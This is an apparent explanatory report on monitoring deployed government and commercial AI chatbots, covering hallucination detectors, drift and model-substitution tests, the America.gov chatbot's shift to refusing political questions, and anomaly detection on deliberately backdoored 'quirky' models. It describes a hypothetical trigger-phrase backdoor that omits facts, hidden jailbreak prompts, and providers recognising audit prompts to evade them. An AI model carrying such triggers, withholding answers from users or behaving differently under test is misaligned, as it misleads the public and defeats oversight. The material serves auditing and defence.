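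Both methods miss false statements that are fluently written. "You can earn up to £180 a week" and "You can earn up to £200 a week" have the same length and nearly the same embedding, because embeddings place sentences on the same subject close together. The methods may also flag a correct answer to a strange question, because its embedding can be far from all the others. They are good at catching gibberish, leaked code and replies in the wrong language, but users can usually recognise these faults themselves.

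### Asking the model again

Some signals relate more directly to whether an answer is true, yet still require no reference answer. One is whether the model gives the same answer when the software repeats the query. If the model is in effect guessing, its answers should vary.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. Their target was what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model might say something else on another try. The software first asks the model the same question ten times, with the random choice of tokens switched on. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each one implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. A language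 model makes these comparisons. Finally, the software calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

SE = −Σ P(C_i) × ln P(C_i)

P(C_i) is the probability of the meaning shared by group i, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the black-box version, P(C_i) is the share of the answers in that group. If all ten answers say the carer will keep her grant, the semantic entropy is zero. If seven say she will keep it and three say she will lose it, the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, about 2.3.

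Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording, averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

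The models in that main test, such as LLaMA 2, are now several generations old. A more basic reason not to apply the result to a government chatbot is that the researchers withheld the passages containing the answers, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. GOV.UK Chat always gives its model the relevant passages.

Later results are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four openly available models of modest size for its main tests. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering and 0.51 to 0.61 on answers based on retrieved documents, the closest match to a government chatbot. These tests differed from the original experiment in using newer models, a wider range of tasks, and five samples per question instead of ten. Another black-box method, which checks whether the extra answers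 contradict the main one, scored 0.61 to 0.71 on the same retrieved-document tests. Variation between answers therefore seems to carry some information about errors, but too little to justify blocking answers on that basis alone.

Dates and amounts can also cause false alarms. In one of the original examples, a model answered "1998" on some tries and "1 October 1998" on others. Both were right, but the software put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. A chatbot that sometimes adds "after tax" to the earnings limit might trigger the same mistake.

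This method also adds cost. Generating ten extra answers to each of 1,000 questions a day means producing 10,000 more answers and comparing their meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls the cost high and proposes a cheaper way to estimate the measure. An operator could also save money by testing only answers on high-risk subjects.

### Falsehoods that never vary

Suppose the carers' chatbot retrieves last year's page. It will tell the carer ten times out of ten that the limit is £180 and that she will lose her grant. The semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect errors a model makes consistently.

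Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each one 15 more times. If every reply had the same meaning as the original, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on mistakes that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

A score below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate the wrong answers as safer than the right ones. This is partly a result of the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for never varying, while some of the correct answers did vary a little. But detectors that work in other ways, including classifiers with access to the model's internals, also did worse on self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern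 holds for today's models, repeated questioning will catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

The researchers suggest using a second model. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made self-consistent errors. Adding signals from a second model improved detection of these errors in every comparison they reported. However, these models were answering from memory, and two models that read the same outdated or altered page will probably repeat the same falsehood. Manipulation tends to produce consistent falsehoods because the manipulator usually wants everyone to get the same wrong answer.

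Errors in long answers can also be hard to detect because later mistakes may look more certain than the first. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint, Chakrabarti (2026) studied runs of false claims within the same answer. In four small models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later false claims than on the first. For example, once a model has wrongly written that the limit is £150, it may confidently explain that the carer would be £40 over it. A detector that checks each claim separately is most likely to catch the first mistake, but the later ones were far more numerous in this study.

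### Checking answers against their sources

Software can also check whether an answer follows from the document the chatbot used. As in the Open Data Institute's study, the software splits the answer into separate claims, but it compares them with the passage the chatbot retrieved. It doesn't need a prepared reference answer, so it can run on any question. A model trained to detect whether one text implies another classifies each claim as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or neither.

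A source-support check can catch some of the errors that a chatbot repeats every time. For example, the chatbot might always tell carers that the limit is £150, a figure from its training data, even though it has retrieved the correct page, which gives £200. Ten identical answers would have a semantic entropy of zero, but the check could catch the error because the claim contradicts the page. It might also have caught GOV.UK Chat's statement that tax-free childcare has no upper income limit, if the chatbot had retrieved a page that gave the £100,000 limit.

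*HalluScan* (2026) notes that these methods depend on splitting the claims properly and finding the right evidence. For example, if the software splits "You will keep your grant at £190 a week if that is your pay after tax" in two and drops the condition, it will test a claim that the chatbot never made. Operators can use a general-purpose language model as the judge, which may pick up subtler problems, but *HalluScan* warns that the judge can also hallucinate and needs considerably more computing power.

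Even a perfect check would only establish that the answer matches the source. A wrong answer passes if the page is out of date or an intruder has changed it. If the words "care grant" lead the chatbot to the rules on nursery fees, a faithful summary of those rules also passes. So does an answer that omits the words "after tax", because the source still supports every remaining claim. The check can't assess a refusal, which makes no claims. When a chatbot sticks closely to its documents, the remaining risk is that the documents are wrong or that it chooses the wrong ones, and this check is weakest at detecting those errors.

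### What official guidance covers

Public bodies can find plenty of advice to monitor their systems but much less on how to do it. The NIST report on deployed AI, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025. One was for staff of US federal agencies (33 people), one for outside experts (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). The report puts the total at more than 250, although these three figures add up to 216. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted everything into six categories of monitoring:

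- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- Human factors: how people interact with it, and whether it is transparent and of high quality.
- Security: where it is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- Large-scale impacts: what wider effects it has on people.

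Charts, drift tests and semantic entropy belong mostly to the functionality category. Practitioners in that category seemed fairly sure what they wanted to measure but had more trouble finding good methods. They lacked reliable reference data, struggled to detect drift and found it laborious to track performance over long periods. Operational monitoring was difficult partly because logs were scattered across different parts of a system. Across the categories, participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring tools, that organisations shared too little information about incidents, and that qualified experts were hard to hire. One said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

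The team recorded what practitioners find difficult but didn't test any of the methods, so their work won't help a public body choose between a control chart and a cumulative sum. It does suggest that as recently as 2025, experienced people had no agreed practice to follow.

The Australian government goes further and makes monitoring compulsory. *Statement 38*, part of its guidance for agencies that use AI, requires them to meet twelve criteria. Agencies must test their systems periodically after deployment, track performance and drift against metrics chosen in advance, and monitor inputs and outputs for misuse and leaks of sensitive information. They must also ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene, which partly addresses the complaint from the NIST workshop.

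One criterion requires agencies to watch for unintended consequences, and the guidance suggests looking for missing data, such as groups of people who aren't using the system at all. No output monitor can detect these gaps, because people who stop using the system, such as a carer who gave up on the chatbot after one bad answer, no longer appear in the logs.

*Statement 38* gives no thresholds, sample sizes or statistical methods. An agency that checks a monthly average and one that runs a cumulative sum for every topic could both claim to comply. Some flexibility is sensible, because a fraud-scoring system needs different metrics from a chatbot. But the statement leaves each agency to work out how large a fault its monitoring would miss.

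### Faults that Anthropic's checks missed

Even a company that builds language models can fail to notice when they get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September of that year. All three were in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others, because someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up questions sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this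 period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Another fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The last fault arose when an update to the software that picks each token exposed a hidden bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The bug depended on unrelated details such as batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

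Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and early trials of changes on small groups of users hadn't picked up the problem. The company says that test scores barely moved because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms.

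A small fault can have little effect on an average. Suppose, for illustration, that a request normally has a 10% chance of a bad answer and a misdirected request has a 20% chance. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.08%, which no practical chart of answer quality would detect. Even if 16% are misdirected, the rate rises only to 11.6%. Counting the short requests that reached the long-text servers would have revealed far more, because that number should have been close to zero. Stray characters are just as easy to count, and Anthropic has since added a test for them. These checks are obvious in hindsight, but someone has to think of them before the fault happens.

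Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also found that its privacy rules made faults harder to investigate, because they limit engineers' access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones. A public body would face the same conflict if its chatbot received questions about illness, debt and family breakdown.

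The company's account is candid, though it comes from the party at fault. The incident matters to public bodies because many of them rent their models. The misdirected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers' risk depended heavily on where they rented the model. A public body that rents a model can't see how its supplier routes requests between servers. Its only evidence of the fault would have been its own chatbot's answers, a few of which had got worse even though its prompt and pages hadn't changed.

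## Asking the same questions from outside and testing for change

Anyone who can open a government chatbot can ask it the same questions every week, save the answers and compare them. If the answers change by more than they normally vary, something in the system has probably changed, and the tester can show roughly when. The tester doesn't need the system's logs, reference answers or permission.

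The case for testing from outside is strongest when the operator itself may have caused the distortion. A public body can keep its logs and system prompt secret, but to mislead the public with an altered answer, it has to let them see that answer. Researchers have already tested commercial models this way, for example in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). However, an unchanged system also gives varying answers, and a few tries are rarely enough to tell this variation from a real change.

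### America.gov's first two days

President Trump launched America.gov on Tuesday 29 September 2026. Its chatbot helps people find federal services and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok models. Reporters immediately asked it about subjects on which Trump disputes the official record. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official federal sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the outcome. It also said that the constitution bars anyone from winning a third presidential election, and that federal climate pages attribute recent warming largely to human emissions.

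Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the site started to change its answers while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When AP asked about the 2020 election again that day, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the news agency AFP asked the chatbot about voter fraud on two days. On Tuesday, the chatbot said official assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the result. On Wednesday, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

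The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* collected similar pairs, including one on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A user asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other services because of Trump's budget law. The chatbot first cited an official estimate that 10.4 million would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it declined to estimate the law's effects on benefits. This refusal matters more for a public information system than the ones about 2020, because people may need to know whether their cover is at risk.

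Wednesday's results were mixed. At about 9.15 am, Avery Lotz of the news site Axios asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election and got a refusal. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in north-west Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had won. Another colleague, in Florida, found that rewording the question could change the response. By late that afternoon, when Axios published *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), Lotz was again getting answers like those from just after the launch. On inflation, AFP got the answer that official data didn't support the phrase "worst inflation ever", but the chatbot refused a similar question from Daniel Dale of CNN the same day, according to The New Republic.

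A White House official told AFP that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate and reliable federal information, but did not elaborate, according to NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*. Axios asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's guardrails, and the agency did not immediately respond.

Experts offered several innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that a factual question might fall so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that it is answered or refused by chance. The reply might also depend on whether Gemini or Grok received the question. Some users might have been seeing stored answers, which America.gov may reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation,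 agreed that chance might be responsible, but said the guardrails could also be shaping the output to suit the president or his party.

An official could have done this by adding an instruction to the system prompt. However, a changed prompt wouldn't show who ordered the change or whether anyone intended its effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok on Musk's social network X.

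Stored answers can't explain all the differences between replies. If the two-hour limit is right, any answer stored on Tuesday had expired by Wednesday morning, so the system was probably still producing both answers and refusals on Wednesday. Chance also seems a weak explanation for the first day's differences, because several people independently got answers first and refusals later. But reporters tend to publish pairs of replies that differ and ignore pairs that match, and nobody in this coverage counted both kinds. The headlines on AP's story in Fortune and the New Republic's article both blame the administration, but neither article shows who changed what. The cause is unproven, though the operator could clear up much of the doubt by publishing the system's instructions and a log of changes.

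### How many times to ask

Suppose an unchanged chatbot refuses a certain election question 30% of the time, at random. (The counts and rates here and in the next two subsections are invented.) A reporter who asks once on Tuesday and once on Wednesday has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of getting an answer followed by a refusal. If ten reporters each do this, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will see the chatbot appear to stop answering the question.

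Asking more often makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose a tester asks ten times on each day, and the chatbot answers all ten times on Tuesday but only four times on Wednesday. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a lopsided result if the day made no difference. There were 20 tries and six refusals. If nothing changed, the refusals were equally likely to fall on any six of the 20 tries, so the probability that they all fell on Wednesday is the number of ways to choose six tries from Wednesday's ten, divided by the number of ways to choose six from all 20:

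C(10, 6) ÷ C(20, 6) = 210 ÷ 38,760 ≈ 0.0054

That is about 0.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester didn't need to know the normal refusal rate, which outsiders seldom know. The figure is one-sided, meaning it counts only a rise in refusals. A tester who would also have been interested in a fall would need to double it to about 1.1%.

Ten tries a day will reveal only a large change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 30% to 50%, the tester would need about 90 tries in each period. That may take a volunteer all day by hand, but a short script could do it with little effort if the operator allows automated questions.

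The carer's question needs one more step, because the chatbot may answer it wrongly instead of refusing. Each week, the tester could ask whether someone who earns £190 will lose the grant, sort the replies into "keeps it", "loses it" and "no answer", and record any earnings limit given. If the chatbot gives the limit as £200 in all ten replies one week and as £180 in six out of ten the next, the tester can compare the two weeks using the same calculation as for refusals.

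Everything except the date should stay the same, including the wording, language and type of account. It also helps to ask routine questions, such as how to renew a passport. If refusals rise on passports as well as elections, the likely cause is a general fault or an overcautious filter. If they rise only on elections, someone may have restricted the subject, although a model update could have the same effect.

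### Stored answers and repeated tries

Fisher's test assumes that each try is independent, and stored answers break this assumption. Suppose the chatbot refuses a question at 9 am and stores the refusal for two hours. A tester who asks the same question ten times before 11 am gets ten refusals. If the usual refusal rate was 30%, ten independent tries would all end in refusal about six times in a million. But the chatbot generated only one answer, which had a 30% chance of being a refusal, so the ten replies count as a single observation.

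If ten newsrooms ask an AI system "Who won the 2020 election?" on the same morning, they may all receive the same stored reply and wrongly treat the matching answers as confirmation.

The simplest remedy is to leave more than two hours between tries, so ten tries take at least 18 hours. Changing a word or two might avoid the stored answer sooner, but the new wording could affect the reply. A tester who uses several wordings should therefore use the same set, in the same proportions, in both periods.

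Chatbots that run on more than one model raise a similar problem. If the software keeps each visitor on the model that answered their first question, ten questions in one session will test only Gemini or only Grok. During faults in 2025, Anthropic's software similarly tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server. Starting a new session for every try reduces this risk.

Testers also need a baseline from before the change. With America.gov, they had only a few hours to collect one, and they could no longer query the original system by the time the refusals became news.

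### Testing many questions at once

Outsiders don't know where a distortion will appear, so they will want to ask about many subjects. But if they test 200 questions and raise an alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, an unchanged system will produce about ten false alarms (200 × 0.05). A campaign group could publish those ten as a list of topics on which the government had secretly altered the system's answers.

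The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of questions. With 200 questions, a result must have a probability below 0.025% to count. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%, but it is so strict that the fall from ten answers to four, which has a probability of about 0.5%, no longer counts. To count, the chatbot's result would have to fall from ten answers to one or none.

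Another method, devised by the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms. To keep that share to 10%, the tester sorts the 200 results from least to most probable, compares the probability of the result in position k with a limit of 10% × k ÷ 200, and flags every result up to the last one under its limit. Suppose 12 election questions each fall from ten answers to four, and nothing else changes much. The limit for the 12th result is 0.6%, and its probability is 0.54%, so the tester flags all 12. The method suits a public information system because a new instruction or a broken filter usually affects a group of related questions.

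Repeating the test on any question that raises an alarm, using only new replies, would also rule out most false alarms. At the 5% level, an average of one false alarm in twenty would appear again.

None of these corrections helps if the tester reads the replies before deciding what to test. Testers should therefore record the questions and the criteria for an alarm before the comparison starts, preferably somewhere public.

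### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Computer scientists have developed more general tests of whether the model itself has changed, usually out of concern about commercial fraud. A company that rents out a model might save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper one, or by "quantising" the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. The customer sees only the text returned by an endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests.

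In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin framed the problem as "model equality testing", which tests the hypothesis that the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model give the same range of responses with the same probabilities. It is a two-sample test because it compares a set of responses from each. The software compares texts character by character to measure how much those from different sets differ, relative to those from the same set. It then repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random sets and checks whether the real difference is larger than the difference in nearly all the shuffles.

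The rank-based uniformity test checks the same hypothesis with less repetition. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to their own copy. They scored each response by how far down its words appeared in the copy's list of likely next tokens, then ranked each endpoint response among the copy's 100 responses to the same prompt. The ranks should spread evenly if the models are the same, with about ten prompts in each tenth of the range, and will tend to bunch together if the models differ.

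Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent between none and all of their requests to an altered model. They averaged the test's power to detect the change across this range, so a score of 1 would mean certain detection at every level. The test scored 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider had added a hidden jailbreaking prompt, and 0.39 to 0.64 when the model was stored at four-bit precision. It was nearly useless at eight-bit precision, scoring 0.05 to 0.13.

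Outsiders have detected hidden prompts without reading them, but those prompts told the model to abandon its safety rules, which probably changes its answers to many questions. A single added line about carers' earnings would affect only answers on that subject, so 100 general prompts would probably miss it.

Gao and colleagues' test flagged the Llama model at two commercial providers in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on another type of graphics card. This is good evidence that the providers' versions behaved differently, but it doesn't show why. The test also flagged a Mistral model at a third provider in every trial, because that provider's software omitted a space at the start of each response. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

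Both methods require running a trusted copy of the model locally. Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, so outsiders can't use these tests on America.gov.

### Detecting change without a copy

A tester without a copy of the model can compare the system's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues test whether the model behind an endpoint has changed since they first sampled it. Their method requires access only to the output, but the tester must be able to set the temperature to zero or close to it.

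One method relies on near-ties, like the one that made a model sometimes write "Queens, New York" and sometimes "New York City". Testers send the endpoint very short random prompts, three times each, and keep any prompt that produces different replies. These prompts, called border inputs, are extremely sensitive because even a tiny change to the model's weights can break the tie. For example, if a prompt used to produce "the" and "a" about equally often but now always produces "the", the model has probably changed.

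Trying one prompt three times would be too few, because a prompt with two equally likely replies gives the same one all three times a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore use five prompts. If nothing has changed, the chance that each of the five gives three matching replies is about one in a thousand. They sample each prompt 50 times at the start, so each later check needs only 15 requests.

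On altered versions of nine small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best black-box alternative scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. An earlier project ran full benchmarks on five commercial services every day but had to stop after 40 days because of the cost.

The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public change log of Together AI, a model-hosting company that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two others may reflect a similar swap. The remaining five are unexplained, so it isn't clear how many were deliberate and how many were side effects of new hardware or software.

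The method doesn't work everywhere. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on at most 78%. On a government website, visitors usually can't set the temperature, and the system adds its own prompt and documents to every question. Stored answers would also cause false alarms, because a prompt that once produced two replies would produce only one until the stored copy expired.

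### Allowing for ordinary settings

Honest providers can fail these tests too, because they choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default system prompts, usually without telling anyone. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (October 2026) therefore tests the broader hypothesis that the responses come from the advertised model under at least one legitimate group of settings.

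The tester sends 200 prompts once each and uses a copy of the model to score how surprising each response is. A provider's ordinary settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the software finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks as typical as possible. It then counts the responses that still look very unusual. A large number is evidence that another model wrote some of them. To set the threshold, the tester runs the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate groups of settings and counts the unusual responses each produces. The requests cost less than 16 cents, but the tester again needs the model's weights.

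TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 apparently honest endpoints that served two openly available models. The false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a simulated provider sent 10% of requests to another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. In the worst case, the substitute was an older release from the same family, on its developer's own platform, and the test never detected it. Even 400 requests didn't help.

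The two tests that compare a service with a trusted copy detected none of the main 10% substitutions when their thresholds were adjusted to tolerate the same range of settings. TokenRhythm adapted these competing tests itself and compared them mainly on short responses, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests some of their power came from flagging harmless settings.

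A public body's critics may disagree about which settings are harmless. *API-TAIL* treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation, which makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the provider has swapped the model. But an official who tells a chatbot not to mention that carers are allowed to work has also changed only the system prompt. A test that tolerates such changes could pass this chatbot even though it withholds that information from carers.

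A dishonest provider might also recognise test prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts partly to make their tests harder to recognise.

### A changed model and a false answer

A change of model may improve the answers. Together AI redirected a Mistral model to a much larger one, and a public body might well make a similar switch to improve its chatbot. Tests for change also can't detect errors that a chatbot has made since its launch.

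The answers can also change while the model stays the same. If an intruder alters the limit on the carers' page, the chatbot will give the false limit, and a weekly question about it will reveal the change. Tests for substitution will miss it because the same model is still summarising the page.

### ChatGPT in users' own accounts

An AI system may answer a blank test account differently from a user with a history on the system, so some researchers collect answers from real users. States United gathered nearly 1,000 responses in two rounds from people in six swing states, CyberScoop reports. For Google's AI, it compared the answers given in private browsing with those given to accounts that had a history of visiting election-sceptical websites.

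Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) made a more systematic attempt just before the US midterm elections. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes tests with 160 people in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine between 31 October and 3 November. Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

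The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether memory was on.

Asking twice with each setting let the researchers measure run-to-run variation. Suppose two answers with memory off usually differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 is evidence that memory matters. Researchers who compared only one answer of each kind would wrongly attribute the full 0.6 to memory.

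CITP found an extra difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. A difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These effects are too small for a user to notice from a single answer, but they could matter across millions of users. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers about whom to vote for.

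The team calls these results preliminary, and one has already changed. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), published on 10 November, quoted an earlier version of the post as saying that answers with memory on cited government websites differently. The 18 November version reports no substantial difference in sources. The more features researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference that later disappears.

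The researchers repeated the tests with 167 people from the same states between 11 and 14 November, about a week after the vote. CITP reports that the effect of memory was similar, at 0.16 standard deviations beyond run-to-run variation. The pull towards the user's own party was 0.08, but this time it could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

ChatGPT's voting advice had changed much more. It now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of these favoured Democrats. Half of the 34 came with memory on, so personalisation doesn't explain the increase. Answers to a repeated set of news questions had almost exactly the same slant as before, which suggests ChatGPT hadn't become more partisan in general.

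ChatGPT's sources had changed too. Before the election, 78% of the voting-advice answers cited Democracy Works, a non-profit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. After the election, none did, and the average length of these answers fell from 506 words to 377.

The researchers could not establish why ChatGPT had become more likely to name a candidate. The election was over, but they had also changed the wording from "Who should I vote for?" to "Who should I have voted for?", and either change could have affected whether a rule about upcoming elections applied. Keeping the original question for some participants in November might have helped to separate the two effects, even though it would have sounded odd by then. They also couldn't show that the loss of Democracy Works had caused the change in advice, because they don't know how OpenAI's system uses that source.

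## Examining the inside of the model

Princeton researchers could see that ChatGPT's voting advice had changed but not why, because they could study only its answers. An auditor with white-box access can also study the calculations that produced an answer. Some manipulations may be almost impossible to find any other way.

Suppose someone plants a backdoor in the carers' chatbot so that it leaves out the fact that carers may work, but only when a question contains the words "on my own". Everything the answer does say is true, so it passes a source-support check, and samples and weekly tests will rarely include the phrase. But the phrase has to change the model's internal calculations, and a checker might be able to detect that change.

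The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), an AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It predicts a picture of a diamond whether the diamond will stay there or a thief will tamper with the cameras. Since the prediction is the same, ARC wants to tell the two cases apart by how the system arrived at it.

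### Scoring an unusual calculation

A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next. The model uses them to calculate numbers, called activations, for each input. Text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each list has 8,192 numbers. A single number rarely means much to a human reader, but similar inputs tend to produce similar lists.

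Mechanistic anomaly detection uses these lists to flag answers that the model has produced in an unusual way. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The checker runs the model on trusted inputs, which are questions that it is known to handle properly, and saves the activations from one layer.
2. The checker calculates their mean, μ, and their covariance, Σ, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.
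3. For a new input with activations a, the software calculates the score (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).
4. It flags the input if the score is above a chosen threshold.

The score is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average, relative to the normal variation in that direction.

An invented example with only two activations shows why the covariance matters. On trusted questions, each activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For one new question, both are 6.5. For another, the first is 6.5 and the second is 3.5. All four values are 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so a check on each activation separately would pass both questions. If d1 and d2 are the differences from the average, the score is:

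(d1² + d2² − 2 × 0.9 × d1 × d2) ÷ (1 − 0.9²)

The first question scores (2.25 + 2.25 − 4.05) ÷ 0.19, or about 2.4. The second scores (2.25 + 2.25 + 4.05) ÷ 0.19, or 45, because its activations moved in opposite directions. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, only one trusted question in a thousand will score above 13.8, so the checker can safely flag the second question.

With thousands of activations, the checker needs far more data. Σ has no inverse if there are fewer trusted inputs than activations in each list, so a checker with a few hundred trusted inputs has to compress the lists first.

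### Models with a "quirk"

To test the method, researchers need models they know are untrustworthy in certain situations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a plausible but faulty rule if it contained Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, a model given a Bob prompt would answer based on whether the city is east of Greenwich.

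The detector learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, with no Bob prompts in its training data. It was then tested on separating Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. Mallen and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of simple classifiers at each layer, not to the raw activations. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most subjects but weaker on state and provincial capitals, science questions and authors, where the models had not learned to treat the two names very differently.

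The detector's task may have been easy, because every normal prompt named Alice and every abnormal one named Bob. It could succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name, whether or not the reasoning was faulty. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for normal prompts and 16 for abnormal ones, and tested the detectors on names absent from their training data. On the model used for this comparison, the extra names made detection harder on most subjects, often much harder.

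They then tried a wide range of detectors on two models. These are the average AUROCs for eight of the ten subjects:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
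| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but a benefits chatbot mostly handles language, and on the language tasks the detectors scored close to chance on Llama. This was partly because Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, implication or science, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed on populations and reviews, where Llama had learned the rules. The population test was also unbalanced, since "true" was the right answer to all of the easy questions and none of the hard ones, although the detectors worked on Mistral despite this.

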